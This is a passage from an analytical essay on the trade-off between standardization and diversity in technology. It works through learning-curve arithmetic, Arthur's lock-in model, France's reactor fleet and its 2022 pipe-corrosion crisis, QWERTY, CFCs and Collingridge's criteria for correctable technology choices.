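The outage partly supports Geer and his colleagues. Computers that ran Apple's system or Linux did not crash, and one shared component stopped hospitals, banks and airlines on the same day. But the cause was a mistake in a security product, not an attack on Microsoft's software, and fewer than 1 per cent of Windows machines were affected. A 50 per cent limit on any one product would not have restricted Falcon, whose market share was many times smaller. Counting machines did not reveal the exposure, because the affected machines included so many that large organizations could not work without.

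Diversity would have helped only in the right places. Suppose an airline needs its check-in, crew scheduling and baggage systems all to work before it can fly, and any security product has a 1 per cent chance of crashing its machines in a given year. If all three systems run the same product, the airline has a 1 per cent chance of being grounded that year. If each runs a different product, the chance rises to almost 3 per cent, because a failure in any one of them grounds the airline. The airline would do better to give each system a backup that runs a different product. The country as a whole benefits if airlines choose different products, because some can keep flying when one product fails.

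Even without diversity of design, CrowdStrike could also have limited the damage by sending the update to a small share of customers first. It adopted such staged releases after the outage. Staging works well against a fault that crashes a machine at once, but a fault that stayed hidden for months would still reach every customer before anyone noticed.

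## The costs of forgone scale and standardization

An airline that runs a different security product on its backup systems has to train its technicians on both products and test every change twice. Such costs are the usual reason not to diversify. Stirling accepts that diversity is rarely a "free lunch". He says its drawbacks can include the loss of economies of scale, standardization and accountability, and the extra cost of dealing with more suppliers.

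Some of these benefits come from size alone, since a factory that makes twice as many turbines seldom needs twice the machinery. Others come from standardization. Compatible equipment lets one region supply power to another, which Japan's two grids largely could not do in 2011. Identical plants can share spare parts and repair crews, and their operators can learn from faults at the other plants. ASNR's *Les centrales nucléaires d’EDF* (2026), a chapter of the French nuclear regulator's annual report, credits the country's standardized reactors with giving both the regulator and EDF, the state-owned company that runs them, solid experience of how they behave. It adds that the same uniformity increases the risk from a generic fault, one that could affect every reactor.

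### The price of splitting a learning curve

Unit costs often fall as producers gain experience. A learning curve describes this with a fixed percentage fall for each doubling of total output. If the fall is 20 per cent, the cost of the $n$th unit is

$$c_n = c_1\,n^{-0.322}$$

because $2^{-0.322} = 0.8$. Suppose a country needs 64 units. If it builds them all with one technology, output doubles six times and the last unit costs $0.8^6$, or 26 per cent, of the first. If it splits them equally between two technologies, each doubles only five times, and the last unit of each costs 25 per cent more than it would have done. With four technologies, it costs 56 per cent more.

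The cost of the whole programme is affected less than the cost of the last unit, because every technology has expensive early units. The table assumes that all the technologies start at the same cost and that every pair differs by 1 on the scale used for $D$.

| Units of each technology | Extra cost of all 64 units | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 0 |
| 60 and 4 | 9% | 0.06 |
| 48 and 16 | 19% | 0.19 |
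| 32 and 32 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 16 of each of four | 49% | 0.38 |

This reverses a result from the earlier discussion of performance. When each option's score was fixed, the first steps away from a single technology gave up the least performance for each gain in diversity. Here, moving from 64 units of one technology to a mix of 60 and 4 costs 9 per cent and adds 0.06 to $D$. Moving from 48 and 16 to an even split also adds 0.06, but costs only 4 per cent. The first few units of a second technology are expensive because producers build too few to get good at making them.

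The example exaggerates the cost of diversity in several ways. Technologies often share components, so experience with one lowers the cost of the other. Two suppliers may also compete, whereas a single supplier can keep the savings from learning as profit. Learning can also run out. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994) presents a model in which the gains from practice on any one technology are bounded, so long-run growth requires repeated switching to better ones, although each switch affects the expertise already built up. If learning in the example stopped after 16 units, four technologies would end at the same unit cost as one, and the programme would cost 25 per cent more instead of 49 per cent more.

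A small country that splits its order between two kinds of solar panel hardly slows learning about either, because manufacturers learn from their worldwide output. Splitting an order between two nuclear reactor designs slows learning more, because builders of nuclear power stations learn much more from local projects.

### Models of the best mix

Planners often don't know which technology will turn out best, a problem the learning curve leaves out because it treats the technologies as equally good. Cowan (1991), in *Tortoises and Hares*, modelled a series of choices among technologies of unknown merit, with a central authority in control. An individual buyer has little reason to try an unproven technology so that later buyers can learn from it, but a central authority can take the value of that information into account. Cowan found that central control can increase the expected value of the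 process, but that one technology still comes to dominate, and it may not be the best.

A sensible authority can settle on the wrong technology because trials cost money and their results are partly luck. A technology that succeeds in 70 per cent of its trials will fail the first two 9 per cent of the time, and an authority that reasonably gives up at that point will never discover its mistake. Central control therefore doesn't guarantee lasting diversity. Whether diversity lasts depends on how much it costs to keep experimenting. Cowan and Foray argue that simulation and electronic networks have reduced this cost, so that developers can afford to maintain alternative designs for much longer.

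David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, considered the trade-off for an industry that develops its technology and its capacity together. A country can learn by repeating one reactor design, by comparing several, or by doing both in turn. Suppose it builds one reactor of each of four designs and then 60 more of the cheapest. With the 20 per cent learning curve, the three discarded designs add about 9 per cent to the cost of the programme. The cheapest of four designs typically costs about one standard deviation less than the average, so the trial pays for itself if the standard deviation is more than about 10 per cent. For a programme of only eight reactors, the standard deviation would have to be nearly 50 per cent.

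The result therefore depends on the size of the programme and how much the designs differ. It also assumes that a trial reveals which design is best, which is reasonable for construction costs but not for a flaw that takes twenty years to appear.

Diversity often arises without any such calculation. *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program* applies David and Rothwell's analysis to China, which by 2000 was buying reactors for four sites from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian vendors. China had so many vendors partly because of constraints on financing, and it was paying the costs of diversity without having chosen it as a hedge.

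The environmental economist Jeroen van den Bergh added another possible benefit of diversity, that two technologies may combine into a third. His *Optimal diversity* (2008) weighed this "recombinant innovation" against increasing returns to scale. Zeppini and van den Bergh solved a more general version in *Optimal Diversity in Investments with Recombinant Innovation* (2013). Their example is a car company that divides its research between petrol and electric engines and might then develop a hybrid.

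In the simplest case, both technologies start from nothing. If a share $\alpha$ of the money goes to one of them, the total value, relative to putting everything into one, is

$$\alpha^s + (1-\alpha)^s + C^s\alpha^s(1-\alpha)^s$$

The exponent $s$ measures returns to scale. At $s = 1$, doubling the investment doubles the value, and at higher values it more than doubles it. The last term is the expected value of the combined technology. $C$ equals $4eI_3/I$, where $e$ is the chance of a successful combination when the split is even, $I_3$ is the budget for developing it, and $I$ is the budget for the two original technologies. An even split is better than specialization if

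$$C > 2(2^s - 2)^{1/s}$$

At constant returns, any chance of a combination is enough to justify an even split. For the split to be worthwhile, $C$ must exceed 0.73 when $s$ is 1.2, and 2.83 when $s$ is 2. The best choice in this case is always either an even split or a single technology, though unequal starting points can change that.

The 20 per cent learning curve corresponds to an $s$ of about 1.47, because doubling a large budget buys about 2.8 times as many units. $C$ must then exceed 1.69. Even if a combination were certain, its budget would have to be at least 42 per cent of the money spent on the two original technologies. When learning is strong, recombination justifies diversity only if a combination is likely and someone will invest heavily in it.

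Zeppini and van den Bergh also consider a version in which a combination becomes more likely as total investment accumulates. Specialization is then best over short horizons, but an even split may become best over longer ones. The stronger the returns to scale, the longer an even split takes to become best, and it may never do so.

The model understates the cost of diversity in one respect, because money spent on the combined technology does not reduce the budget for the other two. It also omits the most important reason for diversifying here, protection against hidden flaws, because it assumes that neither technology can fail. A planner worried about such flaws would have to add that benefit separately.

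### French and American reactors

In the 1970s and 1980s, France and the United States each built about fifty reactors. France started from a single American vendor's design, directed the programme centrally and kept its construction teams stable, while American utilities used many vendors, builders and designs. According to *Lean Methods in Nuclear Power*, which relies on data from the energy researcher Jessica Lovering, the French plants cost 60 per cent less on average and took up to three years less to complete.

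David and Rothwell blamed the lack of standardization for the steep rise in American construction costs. This was probably a large part of the problem, but the United States and France differed in other ways too. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators changed their requirements while many plants were half built, and high interest rates made the delays more expensive. Many American utilities built only one or two reactors. France had one buyer with firm government support, which would have helped even if it had built several designs.

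Analysts also disagree about whether French reactors became cheaper to build with practice. In 2010 the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler estimated that the real cost per kilowatt had roughly tripled over the programme, and called this "negative learning". He did not have the costs of individual reactors, so he inferred them from EDF's annual investment. In 2012 the national auditor published actual costs. In 2010 euros, they rose from about €1,070 per kilowatt for the first pair of reactors, at Fessenheim, to €2,060 for the pair at Chooz, then fell to €1,370 for the last pair, at Civaux.

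So costs rose, but by much less than Grubler had thought. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque analysed the auditor's figures and attributed much of the increase to the move to larger reactors. They also found that costs fell when EDF repeated the same model. For example, EDF built two reactors of the N4 design at Chooz and then two more at Civaux. The Civaux pair cost a third less, and each of its reactors took about nine years to build, compared with more than twelve for the first reactor at Chooz.

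France standardized its 58 reactors within several series, so it did not move down a single learning curve. The new features in each series offset some of what builders had learned from the previous one. This suggests that the long-run learning rate for reactors is well below 20 per cent. If it were 5 per cent, splitting 64 reactors between two designs would raise the cost of the last reactor of each design by only 5 per cent, and splitting them between four would raise it by 11 per cent. A country could then afford two or three well-managed designs, which is far less variety than the American industry had.

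### Cracks in the French fleet

In late 2021, ultrasonic tests at the Civaux 1 reactor gave suspicious readings on the pipes that inject emergency cooling water. EDF (2022) reported that the signs were close to two welds, on either side of a bend, in all four lines of the circuit, where inspectors had found nothing in 2011. EDF cut out the pipes, and laboratory tests showed stress corrosion, which is cracking that occurs when metal is under strain in a corrosive environment. Civaux 2 had similar signs, and EDF also shut the two reactors of the same design at Chooz.

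The problem also affected other designs. EDF identified sixteen reactors as the most susceptible: the four N4s and twelve of the later 1,300-megawatt models. By May 2022 it had shut twelve reactors for inspection or repair of the fault. At the end of August, 32 of the country's 56 reactors were out of service, some for ordinary maintenance.

French nuclear output fell to 279 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2022, the lowest since 1988 and about a quarter below its average for 2016 to 2019. Cour des comptes' *La maintenance du parc electronucleaire d’EDF en France* (2025), a report by the national auditor, gives EDF's estimate that corrosion alone reduced output by about 90 TWh that year. The grid operator attributed about 37 per cent of the lost capacity to corrosion and 10 per cent, or 2.8 gigawatts, to maintenance that the pandemic had delayed. These figures imply that corrosion removed about 10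 gigawatts throughout the year, or about 90 TWh, which matches EDF's estimate. Output recovered to 320 TWh in 2023.

Inspection and repair cost about €1.3 billion. EDF lost far more in operating earnings because it had to buy replacement electricity during the European gas crisis. EDF estimated this loss at €34.4 billion for 2021 to 2024, and the auditor estimated it at €38.4 billion. Both estimates depend on assumptions about when EDF bought the electricity, and neither accounts for the effect of the closures on market prices.

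This comes closer to ignorance than the accident at Fukushima or the loss of Russian gas. Engineers had known about stress corrosion for decades, but ASNR reports that they did not think it could affect these pipes. The Cour des comptes describes the discovery as accidental. But everyone knew that a standardized fleet could develop some generic fault.

By the end of 2024 EDF had checked 55 of the 56 reactors, and repairs had become part of routine maintenance. But in 2025 it found new defects in pipes it had replaced only in 2022. It has found more than 80 cracks over 2 millimetres deep. By the end of 2026 it expects to have checked about 55 per cent of the potentially susceptible welds. ASNR considers the situation under control and plans to give its position on EDF's long-term monitoring strategy in autumn 2026.

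Researchers still disagree about the causes. The layout of the pipes appears to be the most important factor, because it determines the strain on them. Researchers are also studying whether frequent changes in the reactors' output to follow demand added to the wear. If so, some of the damage came from using one technology flexibly in a system that had too little of any other technology.

### Whether standardization helped with the repair

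Standardization did help once EDF had found the fault. After finding the cracks at Civaux 1, engineers knew exactly where to look in three other reactors, and a new ultrasonic technique worked on many more. If each reactor had been a one-off design, EDF would have had to study each one's pipes separately and might have taken years to find the same fault elsewhere. The Cour des comptes judged EDF's response quick and proportionate.

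It is less clear that standardization helped anyone find the fault. EDF had used the same assumptions about which pipes were at risk when inspecting all its reactors, so a mistaken assumption left the same gap in inspections everywhere. The discovery also cast doubt on many reactors at once. EDF needed the same specialist welders for all of them and had to bring some from North America.

There is some evidence that a more varied fleet would have lost less. The older 900-megawatt reactors, which have a different layout, were much less affected. ASN, the regulator's predecessor, noted in its report on 2024 that foreign reactors of the same general type did not seem to have the problem on such a scale. But only some foreign regulators had inspected specifically for it, so some of the difference may be due to less thorough inspection abroad.

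Buying from different suppliers might not have been enough. An earlier generic fault, excess carbon that can make steel brittle, affected 46 steam generators in 18 French reactors. A French forge had made the relevant parts for 20 of the generators and a Japanese company had made them for the other 26. Both companies had made the same metallurgical mistake, much as programmers working separately made the same errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

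### When the premium is worth paying

Suppose a government can build its whole fleet to one design or pay an extra amount $P$ to use two designs equally. Each design will develop an average of $q$ serious hidden flaws over its life, and the two designs never share a flaw. A flaw in the whole fleet costs $L(1)$, while a flaw in half of it costs $L(\tfrac{1}{2})$. With two designs, flaws occur twice as often but each affects half as many reactors. If they typically appear after $T$ years and the government discounts future money at a rate $r$, the second design is worth its cost when

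$$\frac{q\left[L(1) - 2L(\tfrac{1}{2})\right]}{(1+r)^T} > P$$

The bracketed term is zero if losses are proportional to the number of reactors lost, so the premium pays only for avoiding the extra harm of losing many reactors together. That harm was probably large in 2022, since each further purchase of replacement electricity raised an already high price.

The French figures allow a rough estimate. If $L(1)$ is €40 billion and a fault in half the fleet would have cost a quarter as much, the bracket is €20 billion. With a delay of 35 years and a discount rate of 4 per cent, that is worth about €5 billion at the time of construction. The auditor's 2012 figures imply that the fleet cost about €80 billion to build. At a 5 per cent learning rate, using two designs would have added about €4 billion, which is worth paying if each design has at least 0.8 such flaws on average. At 20 per cent, it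 would have added €18 billion, which is worth paying only if each design has more than three. A discount rate of 2 per cent would roughly halve both thresholds.

These sums mix euros of different years and leave out the cost of developing the second design. They also assume that the designs share no flaws, and the two forges show how easily that can be wrong. The condition is easiest to meet when other buyers have already paid for the learning. A country gives up fairly little by ordering two reactor designs that have each been built dozens of times elsewhere, while one that develops its own designs must pay for the expensive early units of each.

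## How technologies become locked in

A widely used technology becomes cheaper as people gain experience making and using it. This also makes it hard to replace, because a new technology has to compete with decades of improvement. A market can therefore lose its diversity even if nobody intended it to.

The economist W. Brian Arthur introduced the standard model of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the best-known version in 1989.

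### How chance can pick a winner

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time as their old equipment wears out, and each chooses A or B and keeps it. There are equal numbers of two types of buyer: R buyers naturally prefer A, and S buyers naturally prefer B. Each technology also improves with use, so a buyer's payoff depends on how many people have already adopted it ($n_A$ or $n_B$):

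| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S buyer | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $a_R$ is greater than $b_R$, and $b_S$ is greater than $a_S$. An S buyer gives up on B when the payoff from A is higher, which happens once

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

From then on both types of buyer choose A, so its lead keeps growing and B never catches up. Likewise, everyone chooses B once its lead exceeds $(a_R - b_R)/r$. The buyers are rational and know their payoffs, and only the order in which they arrive is random.

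Suppose a buyer's favourite technology is worth 10, the other is worth 5, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 2 to its value. Buyers then abandon their favourite once the other technology leads by three adoptions. The table shows the same nine buyers, five R and four S, arriving in two different orders.

| Buyer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
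| First order | R | S | R | R | S | R | R | S | S |
| A's lead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second order | S | R | S | S | S | R | R | R | R |
| A's lead | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 | −7 |

In the first order, A locks in with the seventh buyer, and the last two S buyers choose it against their natural preference. In the second, B locks in with the fifth buyer and ends up with eight of the nine buyers, although most buyers naturally prefer A.

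Until one technology locks in, A's lead is a random walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability. If the lead is $x$, A's chance of winning is $(x+3)/6$, so the first buyer can raise A's chance from a half to two-thirds. (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, gives the general formula with the two outcomes reversed.) Chance matters even when one technology is more popular. If 60 per cent of arriving buyers are R types, B wins 23 per cent of the time.

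Lock-in occurs only if adoption improves the technologies. Under constant returns ($r$ and $s$ equal to zero), all buyers choose their favourite, and each technology ends up with about half the market. Under diminishing returns, a technology gets worse as more people use it, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out. Buyers then switch to whichever technology is behind, so neither can get far ahead. For this reason, Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market. Two technologies can also coexist if both improve at first but eventually stop improving.

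Under increasing returns, a subsidy becomes less effective the longer a government waits to offer it. When A leads by 3, an S buyer gains 1 by choosing A over B, so a subsidy for B of just over 1 would change the buyer's choice. When A leads by 13, the subsidy would have to exceed 21.

### Capital, skills and organized interests

The model leaves out some of the strongest reasons why technologies persist, such as sunk capital. If an old power station costs £40 per megawatt-hour to run and a new one of a better type would cost £60 including construction, the owner will keep the old one, even if nobody would build another like it. Infrastructure has a similar effect. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it. Regulators also write detailed rules for the designs they know, which makes approval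 slower for unfamiliar ones.

Gregory Unruh brought these causes together in *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000). He argued that fossil fuel technologies and the institutions around them developed together and now support each other, forming what he called a "techno-institutional complex". In the United States, for example, petrol taxes paid for highways, which encouraged driving and so raised more tax revenue. Carmakers, oil companies, road builders and motorists all gained a stake in the system. On this account, a cheaper or cleaner technology may not displace fossil fuels unless the surrounding institutions also change.

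Unruh's account explains why such changes are slow, but it is much less useful for predicting how long they will take. Coal supplied about 40 per cent of British electricity in 2012 and none by the end of 2024. A carbon tax helped make coal more expensive than gas, and coal was easier to leave because Britain had already diversified and had gas plants that could run more.

### Was the QWERTY keyboard a mistake?

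The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous alleged case of lock-in to an inferior technology. The economic historian Paul David writes in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 so that its type bars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and rival machines without type bars soon appeared. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row contained the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell more than 70 per cent of English words.

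Touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, was designed for QWERTY machines. Offices bought these machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main rival manufacturers began to offer QWERTY too.

David concluded that the industry had standardized too early on the wrong system. His main evidence concerned a keyboard layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. In experiments by the US Navy in the 1940s, typists who switched to it reportedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

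Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They pointed out that Dvorak himself had apparently been involved in the Navy study. A later test for the US government, described in *Dvorak keyboard layout*, gave a very different result. Earle Strong retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak, and they took 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then continued their training while giving an equally able group extra practice on QWERTY, and found no advantage for Dvorak. Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out awkward facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

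Three ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5 per cent faster, the typist recovers that time after 2,000 hours of typing, or about a year of full-time work. Few people type that much, so it makes sense for most trained typists to keep QWERTY. Beginners have no old skill to lose and could in principle gain a little from learning Dvorak. But few people switch layouts, even though almost any computer now has a setting for it, which suggests that the gain is small. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay 2013) goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient for the machines and users of their time.

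QWERTY shows how a standard persists, but it is a poor example of a costly mistake. David called the story illustrative and left open how common such cases are.

### Harmless and remediable path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that people often confuse. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a country decides which side of the road to drive on. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third degree, the mistake is remediable, because people knew or could have known of a better option that was worth its cost and still failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but think the third is rare.

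Critics of lock-in theory argue that somebody can usually profit from correcting a known mistake. In one of Arthur's examples, the first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B is better once more than thirty people have adopted it. An investor who knew this could buy the rights to B, subsidize the early users and recover the money from later ones. Arthur rules this out by assuming that nobody owns either technology.

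The history of video recorders supports Liebowitz and Margolis on this point. Sony's Betamax format had the American home market almost to itself for about two years. When rival VHS machines arrived in 1977, they could record for four hours against Betamax's two, and they were outselling it within months. The common story that the market chose an inferior format is wrong about both who had the head start and what customers wanted. But buyers could easily compare recording times in a shop, so the case offers little evidence about faults that take years to appear.

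### The light-water reactor

Nuclear power is a better test, because reactors are expensive, last for decades and improve with experience. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary "light" water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. But in the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

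Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light water reactors largely to the US Navy, which chose light water for its submarines and paid for much of the early development. Power companies mainly wanted cheap and reliable reactors, not the compact ones that submarines need, but by the time they were ready to buy, light water had a long lead. American manufacturers extended that lead in the 1960s by selling several plants at fixed prices that proved to be well below cost.

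The history shows how a technology can win for reasons unrelated to its merits in the larger market. Showing that the wrong technology won is much harder. Cowan describes light water as "considered inferior", and *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post, claims that it blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

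The alternatives to light-water reactors have a mixed record. Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well enough for several other countries to buy them. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors were less successful. Construction of the first, Dungeness B, began in 1965, but it did not supply electricity until 1983. In 2021 the physicist Edwin Lyman, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reviewed the main non-light-water designs under development and concluded that most were unlikely to be significantly safer. Some have hazards of their own, such as sodium coolant that burns in air.

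This history does not show what would have happened if the alternatives had received as much money and practice as light-water reactors. When performance depends on use, the winner's present superiority and a neglected rival's poor record are only weak evidence of which was the better choice. Comparing new designs on paper does not solve the problem, because a reactor's faults may not appear until it is built. *Nuclear Power* (National Academies, 1992) judged advanced reactors by criteria such as safety and cost, but it worked from concepts that the vendors had presented.

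### When a hidden fault appears

Lock-in can cause harm even if the locked-in technology was not a bad choice originally. Suppose buyers in the earlier example discover a flaw in A that lowers its value to every new buyer by 20. If A and B had equal numbers of users, even R buyers would now prefer B. But S buyers will still choose A if its lead in users exceeds $(5+20)/2$, or 12.5, and R buyers will if it exceeds 7.5.

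If the flaw appears when A leads by seven, everyone switches to B. If the same flaw stays hidden until A leads by 13, everyone keeps choosing A, although they would all be better off in the long run if the market moved to B. The outcome is even worse if the flaw harms other people, as CFCs did, because buyers then have little reason to consider it.

In second-degree path dependence, a choice that was reasonable given what was known at the time later proves inferior. Liebowitz and Margolis do not consider this inefficient in any meaningful sense, and they are right that nobody deserves blame for failing to act on knowledge that did not exist. An investor could rescue a better technology only by knowing that it was better, so this remedy fails under ignorance. But a planner can know that some choices will turn out badly without knowing which ones, and can therefore take into account how expensive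 each would be to abandon.

Staying with a flawed technology is sometimes right. Once France had built its reactors, repairing their cracked pipes made much more sense than replacing the fleet, even counting EDF's losses from the closures. The harm from lock-in had come earlier, because it left France with few other plants to use during the repairs.

### What has opened locked-in markets

Governments can protect a niche in which producers of a new technology gain experience before they have to compete. In the model, this means paying some buyers to choose B so that A's lead never reaches three. From 2000 Germany guaranteed producers of solar power a high price for twenty years, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent during the 2010s, though Germany's contribution is hard to separate from that of Chinese factories and other countries'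 subsidies. At its peak, support for renewable power cost German electricity customers more than €20 billion a year. Governments also risk protecting a technology that never becomes competitive.

Interoperability rules work differently. If products are fully compatible, a buyer benefits from everyone who uses either one. An R buyer then compares

$$a_R + r(n_A+n_B) \quad\text{with}\quad b_R + r(n_A+n_B)$$

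and always chooses A, while S buyers always choose B. A's lead no longer matters, so both technologies survive. The European Union's common charger rule, which has applied to new phones since December 2024, removes one small reason to stay with a brand. But compatibility does not help when a lead comes from experience in building the technology, as with reactors. The shared interface can also become locked in itself, and a fault in it may affect every product that uses it.

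A phase-out is the most direct method, and the best-measured case is CFCs. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production, and soon strengthened this to a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. As more countries joined, those that stayed out lost CFC trade with more of the world, so increasing returns now favoured leaving the technology.

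Countries have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty covers. The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, peaked around 1994 and has fallen by about a fifth. Its decline slowed unexpectedly after 2012, and scientists traced much of the slowdown to new emissions from eastern China, which then dropped. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

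Conditions for replacing CFCs were unusually favourable. A small number of companies made most of the world's supply, and they could also sell the substitutes. Manufacturers could change the coolant in new refrigerators without changing how people used them. Replacing fossil fuels involves far more equipment and many more companies that stand to lose. Yet governments still took thirteen years after the first warning to agree on cuts to CFCs, and many manufacturers then moved to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons too.

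## Choosing technologies whose errors can be corrected

CFCs turned out to be fairly easy to replace, but this was luck, since nobody had adopted them for that reason. David Collingridge argued that societies should look for ease of replacement when they choose technologies.

Collingridge began with what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted how they would affect air quality or social life. Decades later the effects were obvious, but cars had become very hard to change.

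Collingridge attributed this growing difficulty to what he called entrenchment. Other technologies adjust to the one in use, so changing it means changing them too. In Arthur's model, by contrast, a lead in adoptions is enough to make a technology hard to displace.

Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on predicting harms earlier. Collingridge expected them to fail, because planners usually decide under ignorance. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that nobody can prove a decision right in advance. He therefore advised planners to choose technologies whose errors they could correct, even if another technology was forecast to perform better.

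### What makes a decision easy to correct

A rough sum helps to separate Collingridge's criteria:

$$\text{cost of a mistake} = m + e\,(t_d + t_c) + k$$

Here $m$ is the cost of monitoring the technology, and $e$ is the harm the mistake does each year. People take $t_d$ years to discover the mistake and $t_c$ years to correct it, and the remedy costs $k$. The sum assumes that the harm stops after the correction, which was not true of CFCs.

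Collingridge calls a decision corrigible if this whole sum is small. He calls $k$ alone the control cost. When planners cannot estimate it, he advises them to choose options with low fixed costs, so that they have less money to lose.

Controllability is the ability to steer a whole technology, not just correct one mistake. A government can make carmakers recall a faulty brake within months and still be unable to make a city less dependent on cars. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, stress that the wider public should have this ability too, not only the industry.

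Flexibility means keeping other actions open, which matters because the first remedy people try may not work. A decision is insensitive to error if people can correct a mistake soon enough that it makes little difference to the final result. For example, a town that leases the worse of two buses for a month loses very little.

Collingridge treated corrigibility, controllability and flexibility as equivalent, though the example of the brakes suggests that a technology can have one without another. He also accepted that these properties usually cost money. Somebody has to pay for monitoring and spare capacity before any mistake appears.

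### One large plant or many small ones

Suppose planners expect electricity demand to grow by 100 megawatts a year for ten years, starting eight years from now. They can start building a 1,000-megawatt plant now, which will take eight years, cost £3 billion and have no resale value. Or they can wait seven years and then order 100 megawatts of small plants every year. Each order takes a year to build and costs £375 million, 25 per cent more per megawatt, but the owner can resell the plants for half their price.

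The planners won't know whether the forecast was right until after the first year of expected growth. The table shows what happens if demand stays flat.

| | One large plant | Small plants |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first order to discovering the error | 9 years | 2 years |
| Time to correct it | No correction possible | A few months, to stop ordering and resell |
| Money spent by then | £3 billion | £750 million |
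| Share of that money that is sunk | 100% | 50% |
| Loss if demand never grows | £3 billion | £375 million |
| Total cost if demand grows as expected | £3 billion | £3.75 billion |

The large plant is the better choice if the forecast is right. If there is a chance $p$ that demand never grows, the small plants cost $0.375p + 3.75(1-p)$ billion pounds on average, which is less than £3 billion once $p$ exceeds 22 per cent. Counting interest would lower that threshold, because the planners pay for the small plants later. They can compare the two options without knowing why demand might stay flat, as long as they can say how likely they think it is. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to decide later.

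### The hedging circle

Energy planners usually fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they build for a high forecast just in case. Collingridge argued that this can make the forecast come true, and called the process the hedging circle.

Suppose demand is 100 units and planners build enough capacity for 120. The surplus makes electricity cheap, so people buy electric heaters and use up half of it. Demand is now 110. The planners see growth and build for 132, and demand rises to 121. If planners add a margin $h$ and consumers take up a share $c$ of it, then

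$$D_{t+1} = D_t\,(1 + hc)$$

In this example, the planners' caution alone makes demand grow by 10 per cent each time. Their forecasts look accurate, while anyone who proposes spending the money on insulation seems to risk a blackout. Genus and Stirling explain that expanding the existing system then appears to have a lower cost of error than decentralized supply or greater efficiency.

Demand does not always follow supply, however. Argentina and Paraguay agreed in 1973 to build the Yacyretá hydroelectric dam, which took 38 years to complete. *Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) reports that auditors at the World Bank, one of the dam's lenders, found that the Bank's appraisal had overlooked the risk of slower growth in demand. The Bank discovered the problem before construction was too far advanced, and the auditors found that it several times had good reason to stop the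 project, but it did not.

### Four signs of inflexibility

Before anything goes wrong, planners need to judge how easily a technology's errors could be corrected. Collingridge suggested four warning signs: large units, long lead times, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Large units make each mistake more expensive and leave fewer chances to learn from one unit before building the next. Long lead times delay the discovery of mistakes. With high capital costs, most of the money is spent before the plant produces anything, and special infrastructure is worth little if the technology fails.

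He looked for these signs in tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and the shuttle had all four. When President Nixon approved it in 1972, NASA expected it to replace nearly all American rockets and to fly dozens of times a year. The forecast cost was about $10 million a flight, or less than $60 million in 2010 dollars. NASA could test that forecast only by flying the shuttle regularly, and the shuttle first flew in 1981. By then NASA had paid for large orbiters and for launch and repair facilities designed around them. The Air Force also spent billions of dollars on a second launch site, in California, but no shuttle ever launched from it.

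The shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. Most of its costs were the same however often it flew, so the whole programme cost roughly $1.5 billion for each of its 135 flights. That figure includes development, which NASA's forecast left out, but the running costs alone were several times the forecast.

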